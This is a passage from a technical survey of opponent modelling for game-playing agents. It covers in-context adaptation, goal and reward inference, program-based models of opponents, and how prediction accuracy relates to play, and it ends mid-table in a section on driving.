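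The tests of single encoders are more informative about what to predict. Used alone, the reward encoder did best of the four in predator-prey and foraging but struggled in Kuhn poker, where the opponent's hidden card matters most. The action encoder was generally poor but competitive in football, and each of the four did badly in at least one environment. In foraging and football, MIX also beat a single memory network of the same total size that learned all four predictions at once, so its advantage doesn't come only from the extra training tasks. MIX takes longer to train, at 4.3 hours in predator-prey compared with 3.4 for LIAM and 3.2 for an agent with no opponent model.

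### Adapting through the input

A transformer can take the opponent's recent games as input and adjust its predictions without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined this with search in a system called OMIS. They trained a separate best response to each of ten opponents and recorded games between each best response and its opponent. They then trained a transformer on the recordings to choose the best-response action, predict the opponent's action and estimate the agent's return. Its input included parts of the opponent's earlier games as well as the current game.

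During play, OMIS uses all three outputs to choose an action:

1. For each legal action, it simulates several continuations a few steps long. The transformer supplies both sides' moves and the rules of the game supply the results.
2. It adds up the rewards in each continuation and the estimated value of the final state, then averages over the continuations.
3. It takes the action with the highest average if the size of that average passes a threshold. Otherwise it takes the action the transformer would have chosen without searching.

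Jing and colleagues tested OMIS in predator-prey, foraging and the cooking game Overcooked, against opponents that changed policy every 20 episodes. They varied the mix from ten known opponents to ten new ones. OMIS had a higher average return than the other methods, including LIAM and DRON, in every game and mix. Part of this advantage comes from knowing the game's rules, which LIAM and DRON do not use. When OMIS learned the rules from data instead, its return fell somewhat but was still generally higher than the other methods'.

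They also report how often the transformer predicted the opponent's action correctly:

| Game | Ten known opponents | Ten known and ten new | Ten new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 60.4% | 53.0% | 46.4% |
| Foraging | 63.1% | 59.2% | 56.3% |
| Overcooked | 79.8% | 71.9% | 64.4% |

Jing and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as not significant and take it as a sign of good generalisation, but in Overcooked the error rate rises from 20% to 36%. OMIS still earned the highest returns with these predictions, which suggests that search can work well despite a good deal of error in the opponent model. Some kinds of error still matter, though, as a rival search method with a fixed, hand-written opponent model sometimes did worse than the transformer without search.

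Under the assumptions of their theory, which include a network able to fit its training data perfectly, the transformer without search treats a new opponent as the training opponent with the most similar action probabilities, and plays the best response to that one. In the earlier example, a third runner might always step right. While the chaser is on the runner's left, the runner seems to be fleeing, and after three moves a chaser that models only the other two runners assigns a 99.9% probability to facing the timid one. If the chaser then crosses to the runner's right, it predicts a step left with 90% probability, but the runner steps right. No weighting of the timid and bold runners gives the right prediction on both sides.

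More varied training opponents reduce this problem. According to *SOM* (2026), a paper on opponent modelling for language-model agents, the later method OEOM keeps generating new opponents during training and adapts to them in context. Jing and colleagues had limited OMIS to games without hidden information and to opponents that switch between fixed policies. *StratFormer* (2026) extends in-context adaptation to games with hidden information, also without updating the weights during play. Input length limits all such methods. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that a longer context lets its model handle more opponents, but the model is then larger and needs more compute to train.

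Language models can do something similar without special training. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), an off-the-shelf model reads the earlier rounds of a negotiation and plays the opponent. The simulation is meant to reproduce the opponent's average behaviour over all past rounds, as fictitious play does with counts. When the record leaves the opponent's reply uncertain, the simulated reply tends to favour the modelling agent, much as a default prediction can be too optimistic.

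### States unlike any in training

An embedding helps most in a state that this opponent has not yet visited but other opponents visited in training. In a state unlike any in training, the embedding can still identify the type of opponent from earlier moves, but the training data don't show what that type does there. Suppose the grid gains a tunnel that no training game had. Two moves in the open may be enough to identify a timid runner, but the prediction of whether it will hide in the tunnel depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

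The vector itself can also be wrong, because the encoder learned to interpret moves in the states of its training games and may misinterpret them in an unfamiliar state. If the timid runner passes the chaser on the way to the tunnel, the encoder may register this as boldness and replace a correct summary with a wrong one. The wrong summary then affects the agent's decisions even after the runner has returned to the open.

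None of the experiments with LIAM, MIX or OMIS changed the map or the rules between training and testing, so their results provide little evidence about such states.

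## Inferring an opponent's goal or decision rule

Knowing the timid runner's goal helps the chaser predict whether the runner will hide in the new tunnel. If the runner wants to stay out of reach, the chaser can find the places on the new map that are hardest to get to and expect the runner to head for one of them. In this approach, the chaser uses a few moves to infer something about the opponent that stays the same in every state, such as a goal, a preference or a rule. It then works out the opponent's action in any state by planning towards the goal or applying the rule.

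### Two explanations for the same runner

Suppose the chaser considers two explanations of the runner's moves. Either the runner flees, by the rule described earlier, or it heads for the top right corner whatever the chaser does. To allow for mistakes, the chaser assumes that the runner acts as the explanation implies 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions with equal probability. For the corner explanation, a planner finds the steps that bring the runner closer to the corner. In the open, right and up are equally good, so each has a probability of 45%.

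Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation g:

P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) Π P(a_t | s_t, g), where the product runs over the observed moves a_t in states s_t.

With two explanations, this means multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities after every move. The chaser starts from even odds.

| Observed move | Probability if the runner flees | Probability if it heads for the corner | Odds that it is fleeing |
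|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, chaser to the left: steps right | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| In the open, chaser to the left and below: steps right | 90% | 45% | 2 to 1 |
| In the open, chaser to the right: steps left | 90% | 3.3% | 54 to 1 |

After three moves, the chaser is 98% sure that the runner is fleeing. Play then reaches a state the chaser has never seen, with the runner halfway up the right-hand wall and the chaser higher up and to its left. A fleeing runner would step down, and one heading for the corner would step up. Weighting these predictions by the probability of each goal gives "down" 88% and "up" 4%, even though the chaser has not seen the runner step down in any state. A count table would give each 20%.

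Most of the evidence comes from the third move. In the earlier example of 40 moves with the chaser always on the left, "flees" and "always steps right" both give every move a probability of 90%, so the odds between them never change. A single move with the chaser on the other side would change the odds by a factor of 36. The chaser can therefore learn faster by choosing where to stand. Albrecht and Stone describe planning methods that include the value of such information when comparing actions. They add that random exploration does not account for the risk of influencing the opponent in unintended ways.

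Each explanation here is a type, a complete description of how an opponent behaves. As Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, an agent with such types can plan even for situations it has never met. They tested such an agent in 78 repeated games with two actions per player. It had ten candidate types, including the opponent's true type, which it often identified within three to five rounds. Its initial beliefs could still affect its payoffs much later, because they changed its first moves, and the opponent adapted to those moves.

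### Working out what an opponent values

Many opponents care about several things at once. Utility reconstruction estimates how much each one matters, usually by assuming that the opponent maximises a weighted sum of features. The runner's sum might be w₁ times its distance from the chaser minus w₂ times its distance from the corner. Albrecht and Stone describe a method that fits a set of weights for each depth to which the opponent might search, then keeps the depth and weights that best reproduce its moves. In negotiation, Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) started from a finite list of possible weightings and updated the probability of each after every bid.

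Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is nearly optimal. A common model of "nearly" is the Boltzmann policy:

p(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where Q(s, a) is the opponent's expected return from action a under the candidate reward, and the sum runs over its actions b.

The number β measures how reliably the opponent picks the better action. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, an opponent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time. The learner chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. It predicts the opponent's action in an unvisited state by calculating Q there under that reward.

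Many rewards fit the same actions equally well. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the action probabilities unchanged. So does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state, because this lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups rewards that produce the same Boltzmann policy, since even unlimited data from that policy cannot distinguish them. It also notes that a learner often doesn't need to distinguish them, because they may all lead to the same result. For a modelling agent, this is true if all the rewards that fit the data predict the same action in the states that play will reach.

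The two changes above are harmless, but others are not. Suppose the runner keeps pressing "right" in the open. It may be rewarded for being further right or for pressing that button. Both rewards predict the same actions on a normal grid. On a patch of floor where the controls are reversed, a runner rewarded for being further right would press "left", while one rewarded for pressing "right" would keep pressing it. The learner needs to see the runner in both conditions to tell which reward is correct.

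*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes to a reward leave optimal behaviour unchanged in each of several tasks, and so how ambiguous the reward remains when a learner combines evidence from those tasks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve this ambiguity, and develops algorithms for choosing those dynamics. An agent modelling an opponent can rarely choose them, because it can change its own position but not the rules of the game.

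### Opponents that are not rational in the assumed way

To infer an opponent's reward from its actions, the learner has to make an assumption about how the opponent chooses actions given its reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same preferences can give an action different values if the agent plans differently or expects something different from its partner. If the learner's assumption is wrong, it may mistake a limit on the opponent's abilities for a preference.

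Suppose a runner flees only when the chaser is within three steps and otherwise moves at random. It makes 100 moves either towards or away from the chaser. Of the 90 at long range, 45 are away, and all ten at close range are away. A learner that assumes the runner always sees the chaser, and cares equally about distance everywhere, infers from the 55 moves away that the runner has little preference for avoiding capture. It therefore predicts "away" with a probability of 55% at close range, where the correct figure is 100%. Adding an unknown sight limit to the model would solve this, but only if the designer thinks of it.

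Inferring an opponent's goal also depends on what the opponent knows. In an experiment in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a person looking for lunch walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one that is not yet in view, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the person probably likes Japanese food best. If it was open, the same route suggests weak or inconsistent preferences. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to keep track of what the person could see at each step.

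Gelpí and colleagues used language models to supply the explanations that a designer would otherwise have to write. The model lists 20 possible preferences and, at each step, estimates how likely each action would be under each of them. The method then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, this method with GPT-4o gave the correct order of preference a probability of 48%, compared with 1% when GPT-4o was asked for the probabilities directly. Smaller models gained more from this method because they were poor at calculating the probabilities themselves.

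*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar procedure for a robot and a person who see a target construction from different sides. For every target the person might have in mind, a language model generates plausible actions and compares them with what the person did.

### Using the agent's own policy as the model

An agent that has learned to pursue goals of its own already has a model of how someone pursues them. In Self Other-Modeling, which Raileanu, Denton and colleagues introduced in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent looks for the goal that would have made it act as the other player did. Its policy network takes the state, its own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. In each episode, it does the following:

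1. It starts with equal belief in every goal the other player might have.
2. After the other player acts, it runs its own network from that player's position, with the estimated goal in place of its own. Where the network expects an estimate of the partner's goal, the agent enters its own true goal, as though the other player already knew it.
3. It compares the resulting action probabilities with the action it saw, and adjusts the estimated goal to make that action more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.
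4. It chooses its next action using the goal that now seems most likely.

The agent makes several adjustments after each move, ten in most of the experiments. The weights change only at the end of an episode, in response to reward.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three games with hidden goals. They compared it with an agent that had no model of the other player and two that learned to predict the other player's next action. An agent that was given the other player's true goal served as an upper limit on performance.

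In the first, the Coin Game described earlier, each partner has a colour that the other does not know. The shared reward is the square of the number of coins in one partner's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Four coins in each partner's colour earn 32, while four in one partner's colour and two in each of the other colours earn 16. Self Other-Modeling earned more than all three alternatives and collected clearly more coins in its partner's colour than in the useless one. The two action predictors predicted correctly about half the time, but their agents collected as many useless coins as coins in their partner's colour. Predicting the partner's next step evidently did not reveal which coins the partner wanted.

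In the second game, two rivals compete for the ingredients of their recipes, and only one can succeed. Self Other-Modeling won about 75 to 80% of games against the three alternatives but lost heavily to the agent that knew its rival's recipe. In the third game, one partner must stand on a switch that opens a door for the other. Self Other-Modeling again did best on average, though by a smaller margin. Its agents first had to learn both roles, since an agent that has never walked to a door cannot use its own policy to recognise a partner doing so.

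The agents correctly identified the other player's goal and kept that answer until the end of the game in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of these correct identifications came within the first five steps. Training took longer than for the other methods because of the repeated adjustments.

The method depends on the two players being alike. Suppose the chaser always goes up first and then right to reach the top right corner, and assumes that the runner does the same. The runner starts in the bottom left corner and is also heading for the top right, but it goes right first. The chaser therefore takes each step right as evidence that the runner is heading for the bottom right corner. If it updates the odds as in the first example, each of the nine steps along the bottom wall multiplies the odds for the wrong corner by 36, and each of the nine steps up divides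 them by 36, so the odds are even again only when the runner arrives. A planner that treats all shortest routes as equally good would not make this mistake. Raileanu and colleagues left opponents with different abilities or strategies, and new partners at test time, for later work.

### Opponents as programs

People often act from routine, without weighing up goals. Someone who doesn't know where a pedestrian is going can still predict that they will wait for the green light and then cross. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) represents such routines as short computer programs. Its method, ROTE, takes about 20 observed moves and prompts a language model to write 30 Python programs that could have produced them. The programs can have internal states, such as "moving left until a wall", so they can describe behaviour that depends on more than the current position.

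ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action per step, which receives a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. With six actions, ε = 0.1 and equal priors, a program that predicts all 20 observed moves correctly is 2,025 times as probable as one that predicts 18. ROTE replaces programs that predict almost nothing correctly. For a new state, it runs the best programs and adds up their weighted predictions.

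Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that followed ten hand-written scripts on a grid, such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. They also tested it on people acting out the same scripts and on simulated household robots controlled by a language model. They compared ROTE with other methods, including prompting a language model to predict the next action directly and AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then applies Bayes' rule to them. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly, using its best result across three small language models.

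| What the method predicts | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents on the grid, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People on the grid, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robots, the next tool used | 54% | 33% | 5% |

AutoToM scored 0% on all three tests with two of the three models, which is worse than guessing. It seems not to have worked with models of this size, so its results are weak evidence against inferring goals in general.

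In the test closest to the problem of unvisited states, ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps on one map, then predicted its next ten actions on a new map, using the same programs and weights and no further observations. A rule such as "follow the wall anticlockwise" still applies when the wall is somewhere else. ROTE was less accurate than on the original map but significantly more accurate than every alternative, including a neural network trained on about 45,000 recorded moves by the same ten agents.

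ROTE's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 25 people who predicted the same kinds of behaviour. People were better at predicting agents with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and ROTE was better with some repetitive patterns. The language model sometimes missed an agent's routine. It described one patrolling agent as exploring at random, and a program based on that description would be little more accurate than a count table's default prediction.

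Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) set a harder version of the task in *RevengeBench*. A language model has to rebuild a hidden opponent's program from its play in one of five games, including poker and a snake game. There are 75 opponents, with programs of up to about 440 lines. In each of five rounds, the model sees 20 new games and revises its reconstruction. It can also write up to five opponents of its own to play against the hidden program, which lets it create states that ordinary play would not reach. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake meant to survive long enough to meet more varied situations, while a weaker model often submitted one that did nothing.

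The score compares the actions of the two programs in the same states, with partial credit for near misses such as betting 90 chips instead of 100. Twelve language models closed between 34% and 72% of the initial gap. For GPT-5, the average difference fell to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could write its own opponents, and to 0.16 when it could only watch. A version of ROTE's method, in which GPT-5 wrote five programs after one round of observation, reached 0.23. Repeated revision did better in this comparison, but Jha and colleagues used 30 programs for ROTE, not five. GPT-5.5 with more reasoning and a better set of tools reached 0.08.

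Rahmani and colleagues also asked five language models to write a program to beat each of 20 hidden opponents. The models won more often when given a reconstruction of the opponent's program than when given only the rules, and more often still when given the opponent's real code. Weaker models gained most. The hidden opponents were all fixed, so none adapted to being studied. Different programs can also behave almost identically in every game the model sees, in which case the model cannot tell from those games which program is right for the others.

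### Data and computation

These methods need few observations of the opponent because they start with more knowledge. The table compares them with methods that predict actions directly.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Observations of this opponent | Work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count table | Nothing | At least one in every state | Looking up a row |
| Neural action predictor | Nothing, or many games against similar opponents | Thousands or more, or a few with an embedding | One pass through the network |
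| Bayesian goal inference | A list of goals and the rules of the game | A few that distinguish the goals | A plan for every plausible goal |
| Self Other-Modeling | An agent trained in the same game | Often five or fewer | Several passes to adjust the goal |
| ROTE | A language model | About 20 | Running up to 30 short programs |

The language model's knowledge comes from its training data, which, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge, include many grid games and programs that play them. ROTE might therefore do less well in a game unlike any that people have written about.

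Planning takes little computation when the goal is a fixed place. On the 10 by 10 grid, the chaser can calculate the distance from every cell to each of 100 possible destinations, which gives 10,000 numbers, and reuse them until the map changes. A runner that plans its escape has to plan over all 10,000 pairs of positions and assume how the chaser will pursue it. If both agents reason about each other's plans, the computation increases steeply. ROTE is slower than a direct predictor for the first action because its language model has to write the programs. After that, ROTE only has to run them, so it was much faster than the other language-model methods over many steps.

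### When the truth is not on the list

Goal inference works worst when none of the hypotheses is right, because Bayes' rule only compares them with one another. Suppose the runner is doing something the chaser has not thought of, and each of the chaser's two hypotheses gives one action per state a probability of 90%. Over 50 moves, "flees" predicts 20 correctly and "heads for the corner" predicts 15. The odds in favour of "flees" over "heads for the corner" are then 36⁵, or about 60 million to 1. The chaser is almost certain of a hypothesis that is wrong on 60% of moves, and it will still be about 90% confident in its next prediction.

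Adding a third hypothesis, that the runner picks its actions at random, would reveal the problem. It gives every move a probability of 20%, and after the same 50 moves it is favoured over "flees" by about 100 trillion to 1. With these numbers, a hypothesis must predict at least 58% of moves correctly to do better than random choice. Gelpí and colleagues included a random-choice hypothesis, and when the Japanese restaurant was open, their method gave a total of 42% of the probability to it and two similarly loose hypotheses.

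*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) gives a more general check of whether a hypothesis could have produced the observed actions at all. Its algorithm samples a sequence of actions from the hypothesis, scores the sampled and real sequences against the predicted probabilities, and learns during play how much the scores would differ by chance alone. If the real difference is too large, the agent rejects the hypothesis. For example, a runner that follows its supposed rule 90% of the time should match it on about 45 of 50 moves, give or take two, so 20 matches would be clear grounds for rejection.

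Without such a check, an agent can keep acting on a wrong hypothesis even as it fails. In an example from Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, the agent has to choose the same action as an opponent that alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's only hypothesis is that the opponent alternates right, left, right, left, so it chooses wrongly in every round while expecting to succeed. A wrong hypothesis can do less harm if it is similar to the truth. Albrecht and Stone cite a pursuit experiment by Barrett and colleagues in which the agent did well without the true type on its list, as long as the list contained a similar one. Similarity doesn't help if the opponent has no goal of the assumed kind, like the rival that simply tracked Petran and Edelkamp's agent.

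Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy suggest adding a model that learns from the opponent's actions to the list of hypotheses, so that its weight grows as its predictions improve. If that model is a count table, it will eventually take over in states that keep coming up. In unvisited states, a chaser that has rejected all its other hypotheses still has only the default prediction. But it knows this, which it could not have learned from the odds of 60 million to 1, and it can fall back on a cautious policy.

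## Measuring prediction in new states and its effect on play

Most of the accuracy figures above come from test games much like the training games, with the same map, the same rules and often the same opponents. A model can score well on such games even if it has learned nothing that carries over to new states.

### Holding out states

Researchers usually test a predictor on a random held-out share of the recorded time steps. Suppose the chaser records 100,000 of the runner's moves, spread evenly over the 10,000 position pairs, and keeps a random 10,000 for testing. Almost every test move comes from a pair that also appears in the other 90,000, so a count table scores nearly 100%. If the test set instead contains every record of 1,000 pairs, the count table has no data for those pairs and scores 20% by guessing, while the nine-class table based on the signs of the offset still scores about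 80%.

Holding out random pairs of positions is still an easy test, because the training data contain nearly the same pairs with one agent a cell away. Holding out a whole region is harder. If the test set is every pair with the chaser to the runner's right, a model that learned "always step right" from pairs with the chaser on the left gets every move wrong. A new arrangement of walls is harder still. New maps and new opponents need separate tests.

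In a simulator, the tester can also return to a state and try an action that was never taken there. *Twin* (2026) does this for a program that learns the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them. The program's model must reproduce every recorded step before the program may act, but a model that had only memorised the record would also pass that check. The test therefore replays each game to states the program visited and tries actions it never took there. This gives 20,790 tests over 25 games, and a prediction counts as correct only if it matches all 4,096 cells of the next frame. Because the program has already visited these states, the test measures generalisation close to its own experience. An equivalent test for an opponent model would place the opponent in a chosen state and record what it does.

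Test states should reflect how the agent will use the model. In the earlier example, a model that was wrong only when the runner was trapped scored 98.7% on data from a wandering chaser, although a good chaser traps the runner at the end of every chase. A tester can catch this error by also scoring the model on states that the improved agent reaches.

### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy averaged over all test steps hides how well a model predicts in new states. Suppose 10% of the test steps are in unvisited states. A count table that is right 100% of the time in visited states and 20% of the time in unvisited ones scores 92%. A network that is 90% accurate in both scores 90%, so it looks slightly worse. If the agent changes its play and half the steps are now in unvisited states, the table drops to 60% and the network stays at 90%. Reporting accuracy separately for states with no earlier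 visits, one visit, a few and many would show the table's weakness before the agent changes its play. In games with continuous positions, the distance to the nearest training state can replace the number of visits.

The share of correct top guesses also doesn't measure confidence. Suppose the opponent goes left 60% of the time, and two models predict "left" with probabilities of 60% and 99%. Both are right on 60% of moves, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0), and it is 0.24 for the first model and 0.39 for the second. A constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. The difference affects play if an agent can make a bet that wins 1 when the opponent goes left and loses 2 when it goes right. An agent using the first model would decline the bet, while one using the second would accept it and lose 0.2 per bet on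 average.

Finally, a prediction score means little unless it is compared with that of a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the opponent's most common action or repeats its last one. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* uses a static baseline for this comparison. When the paper doubled its model's prediction horizon, the predictions got worse but still clearly beat the baseline on most measures of the economy, development and the player's own side.

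### Count models against a relational network

In Cooperative Navigation, one of the games in Höpner's comparison, the trivial predictor was hard to beat. Two agents on a 6 by 6 grid earn a reward on every step in which they cover both target tiles. Trained agents walk to a tile and stay there for the rest of the 30-step episode, so always predicting "stay" is right 88% of the time. That leaves only about 3.6 steps per agent per episode on which another predictor can do better. The second game was Stag Hunt, the game with apples and stags, on a 16 by 16 grid.

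Höpner trained agents for both games, recorded 500,000 episodes of their play to fit the predictors, and tested on 2,500 more. Three predictors were count models with chosen features. The first used the agent's last action and its horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest tile or apple. The second added the other agent's position. The third used a longer history, five actions in Stag Hunt and six in Cooperative Navigation. The fourth predictor was the relational forward model, the graph network that Tacchetti and colleagues introduced.

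In both games, the network predicted more steps before its first mistake than every count model did. This measure suits Cooperative Navigation better than overall accuracy does, since a model that always predicts "stay" usually makes a mistake right away. But it depends heavily on the opening, and a model that is wrong only on the first step of each episode scores zero. The count models also ranked differently on the two measures. Adding the other agent's position lengthened the error-free run but did not raise overall accuracy, and adding more past actions did the opposite.

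The count models probably lost because their features merge states in which the agent acts differently. In Cooperative Navigation, when another agent already occupies the nearest tile, the agent heads for the other tile, but none of the count models' features records where that tile is. Empty rows can't explain the loss, because the simplest count model has fewer than 1,000 rows there, and 500,000 episodes of 30 steps supply at least 15 million observations. The test episodes started from random positions on the same grid with the same trained agents, so they show how well the models handle new arrangements but not new maps or partners.

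Höpner then measured the effect on play by giving the predictions to a new learner paired with one of the trained agents, as Tacchetti and colleagues had done. In Cooperative Navigation, this made no noticeable difference to how much experience the learner needed. Even a learner given the partner's true action probabilities did no better, so a more accurate predictor would not have helped. The learners went to the nearest tile and switched to the other if the partner got there first, which they could see without a prediction.

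In Stag Hunt, the learner with the relational model reached an average reward of 20 in about 3 million fewer steps than the learner without a model, but the learner without a model reached it up to ten hours sooner. Each training update took 0.63 seconds with the relational model and 0.32 without it, so the model has to halve the number of updates to match the training time of the learner without it. In Cooperative Navigation, it has to cut them to a third. The count model added almost no time, but its results in Stag Hunt varied too much to interpret, and Höpner ran only two repetitions of that game.

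The ten hours depend on how long each step of experience takes to collect. These grid games take one or two milliseconds to simulate a step. If the learner had to practise with a person or a physical robot, saving 3 million steps would matter far more than the extra computation.

### Predicting where a hidden opponent is going

Cooperative Navigation leaves little to predict because agents can see everything. Petran and Edelkamp made the opponent hard to see, to varying degrees. Two agents compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid. The dense map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the sparse map has seven pieces spread out behind walls. An agent sees either two or five cells in each direction, and never through walls. Each piece is worth 1, or 0.5 to each agent if they arrive together. The maps are symmetrical, so two equally good players should each average half the food.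 Petran and Edelkamp call this average the game value, and it is 2.5 on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

The transformer reads the learner's recent observations and produces a heatmap of the probability that each cell is the opponent's destination. After each game, the training program finds which piece of food the opponent reached next and uses that cell, slightly blurred, as the label for the steps before it. The learner's value network receives the heatmap as an extra input layer, alongside the walls, the food and the learner's own position. The baseline is the same network without the heatmap.

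Petran and Edelkamp trained both agents against a greedy opponent that heads for the nearest food. On the sparse map, with updates that used three steps of rewards, the agent with the heatmap recovered 95% of the game value with short vision and 99.9% with long vision, while the baseline recovered 77 to 88%. On the dense map, both agents reached 96 to 101%, because an agent that loses a race there has another piece of food nearby.

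In a second test, Petran and Edelkamp checked whether the agent uses the heatmap during play or only benefited from it in training. They replaced the heatmap with zeros after training and had the agent play the same opponents again. The table gives the results on the sparse map with three-step updates, in pieces of food per game.

| Opponent | Vision | With heatmap | Heatmap blanked | Lead over baseline with heatmap | Lead over baseline when blanked |
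|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (the training opponent) | 2 cells | 3.33 | 2.23 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 cells | 3.50 | 3.02 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Forager that picks food at random | 2 cells | 2.77 | 2.10 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Forager that picks food at random | 5 cells | 2.81 | 2.57 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 cells | 2.09 | 1.71 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 cells | 2.29 | 2.17 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

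Against the greedy opponent, blanking the heatmap made the agent's result worse by 1.1 pieces with short vision and 0.5 with long vision, so the agent relied on the heatmap more when it could see less. But the blanked agent also did worse than the baseline, which never had a heatmap, so part of the loss must come from giving the network an input unlike any in its training, as Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge. Feeding it heatmaps from other games would be a cleaner test. The baseline also lacks the transformer's history of up to 50 observations, so some of the full agent's lead over it may come from memory in general rather than from predicting destinations.

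Against the tracker, which sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learner, the lead over the baseline disappears (+0.12 and +0.02, with only three training runs per setting). The tracker also gives up about 2.2 pieces of its own food for each piece it takes from the learner.

The random forager is the "unseen" rival mentioned earlier, which was new to the learner but not to the pretrained transformer. The predictor has not been tested on an unfamiliar forager.

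The results differed when training was unstable. With one-step updates, the baseline sometimes failed badly, and on the sparse map with long vision all three runs ended at 37 to 46% of the game value. The agent with the heatmap never collapsed. Even with its heatmap blanked, it led the baseline by 0.28 to 0.92 pieces on the sparse map, so much of the benefit there came from steadier learning. Comparing only the final scores would have wrongly attributed all of it to prediction.

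### Language models that play well and predict badly

A language model can improve at a game without learning to predict its opponent, and Xie and colleagues built their hide-and-seek test to tell the two apart. Each game has 50 rounds. In each round, the seeker earns 1 if both players choose the same option and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider receives the opposite payoff. The opponents include simple rules, such as repeating an action that won and switching after a loss, and learners at three levels. The lowest-level learner learns which option the model favours, and the higher-level learners also reason about how the model learns.

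Xie and colleagues separately measured the points won in live matches, how well the model predicted the opponent's next action in recorded matches, and the effect of giving the model information it would normally have to infer.

Before training on examples of good moves, Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider against the highest-level learner. After training, it won an average of 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. A player that flips a coin averages zero in this game against any opponent, so the model may have improved mainly by becoming less predictable. Its forecasts remained worse than a constant 50%, as described earlier. Poor forecasts can be harmless in this game because every forecast above 50% leads to the same choice.

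Reinforcement learning produced larger scores against the easiest target, the rule that repeats winning actions. One trained model averaged +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against this rule, out of a possible 50. It scored only +1.0 and +0.5 against the highest-level learner, and lost to GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, by 8.6 and 17.5. A player can beat the simple rule by reacting only to the last round, so the high scores are weak evidence that the model estimates probabilities.

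A model may fail to act on its predictions, or it may act on predictions that are wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had to state the opponent's next action and its own best reply. As seeker, its stated reply fitted its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, fewer than guessing would give. After training that rewarded accurate probabilities, it had learned to act on its predictions, and the fields of its answers agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts were off by 34 percentage points, compared with 28 for a constant forecast of 50%, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

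Requiring a model to write out its prediction before acting does not reliably help either. With this requirement, GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per match as hider against the highest-level learner, but its gain as seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen2.5-32B lost about 27 and 32 points against the simple rule with the same kind of instruction, although those runs also differed in their prompts.

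Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could use a correct account of its opponent's beliefs much better than it could infer one. When they told it how likely the opponent thought each of the model's actions to be, its forecast error fell from 21 to 12 points, and its choices matched the best action in 52 of 54 decisions instead of 36. Beliefs taken from other matches did not have this effect. When GPT-5.4 had to estimate the opponent's beliefs itself, its estimates were worse than a constant 50%. The history did contain usable information, since a small predictor trained for the task had an error of 14 points on the same observations, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4.

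This evidence comes from 54 decisions in six recorded matches of a game with only two actions. The supplied belief also nearly reveals the answer. A seeker who expects the model to hide on the left will look there, so the model needs only a simple rule to respond. Xie and colleagues have not yet tested in live play whether the models with better forecasts score more.

### Accuracy and return in driving and team games

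A driverless car, like an agent with an opponent model, has separate components for prediction and planning. One predicts where other road users will go, and the other chooses the car's path. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined several predictors with two planners and simulated 50 scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, in which the car had to interact with others. It used these scenes because most recorded traffic requires no prediction. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so a predictor that looked up the recording made no errors.

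The simple planner uses only the most likely prediction. The other planner prepares a plan for each of several possibilities and delays committing to one. The prediction error below is the average distance in metres between the real path and the best of six predicted paths. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the car is at fault in a collision.

| Predictor | Error on recordings like the training data | Error while driving | Score, simple planner | Score, planner with several plans |
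|---|---|---|---|---|
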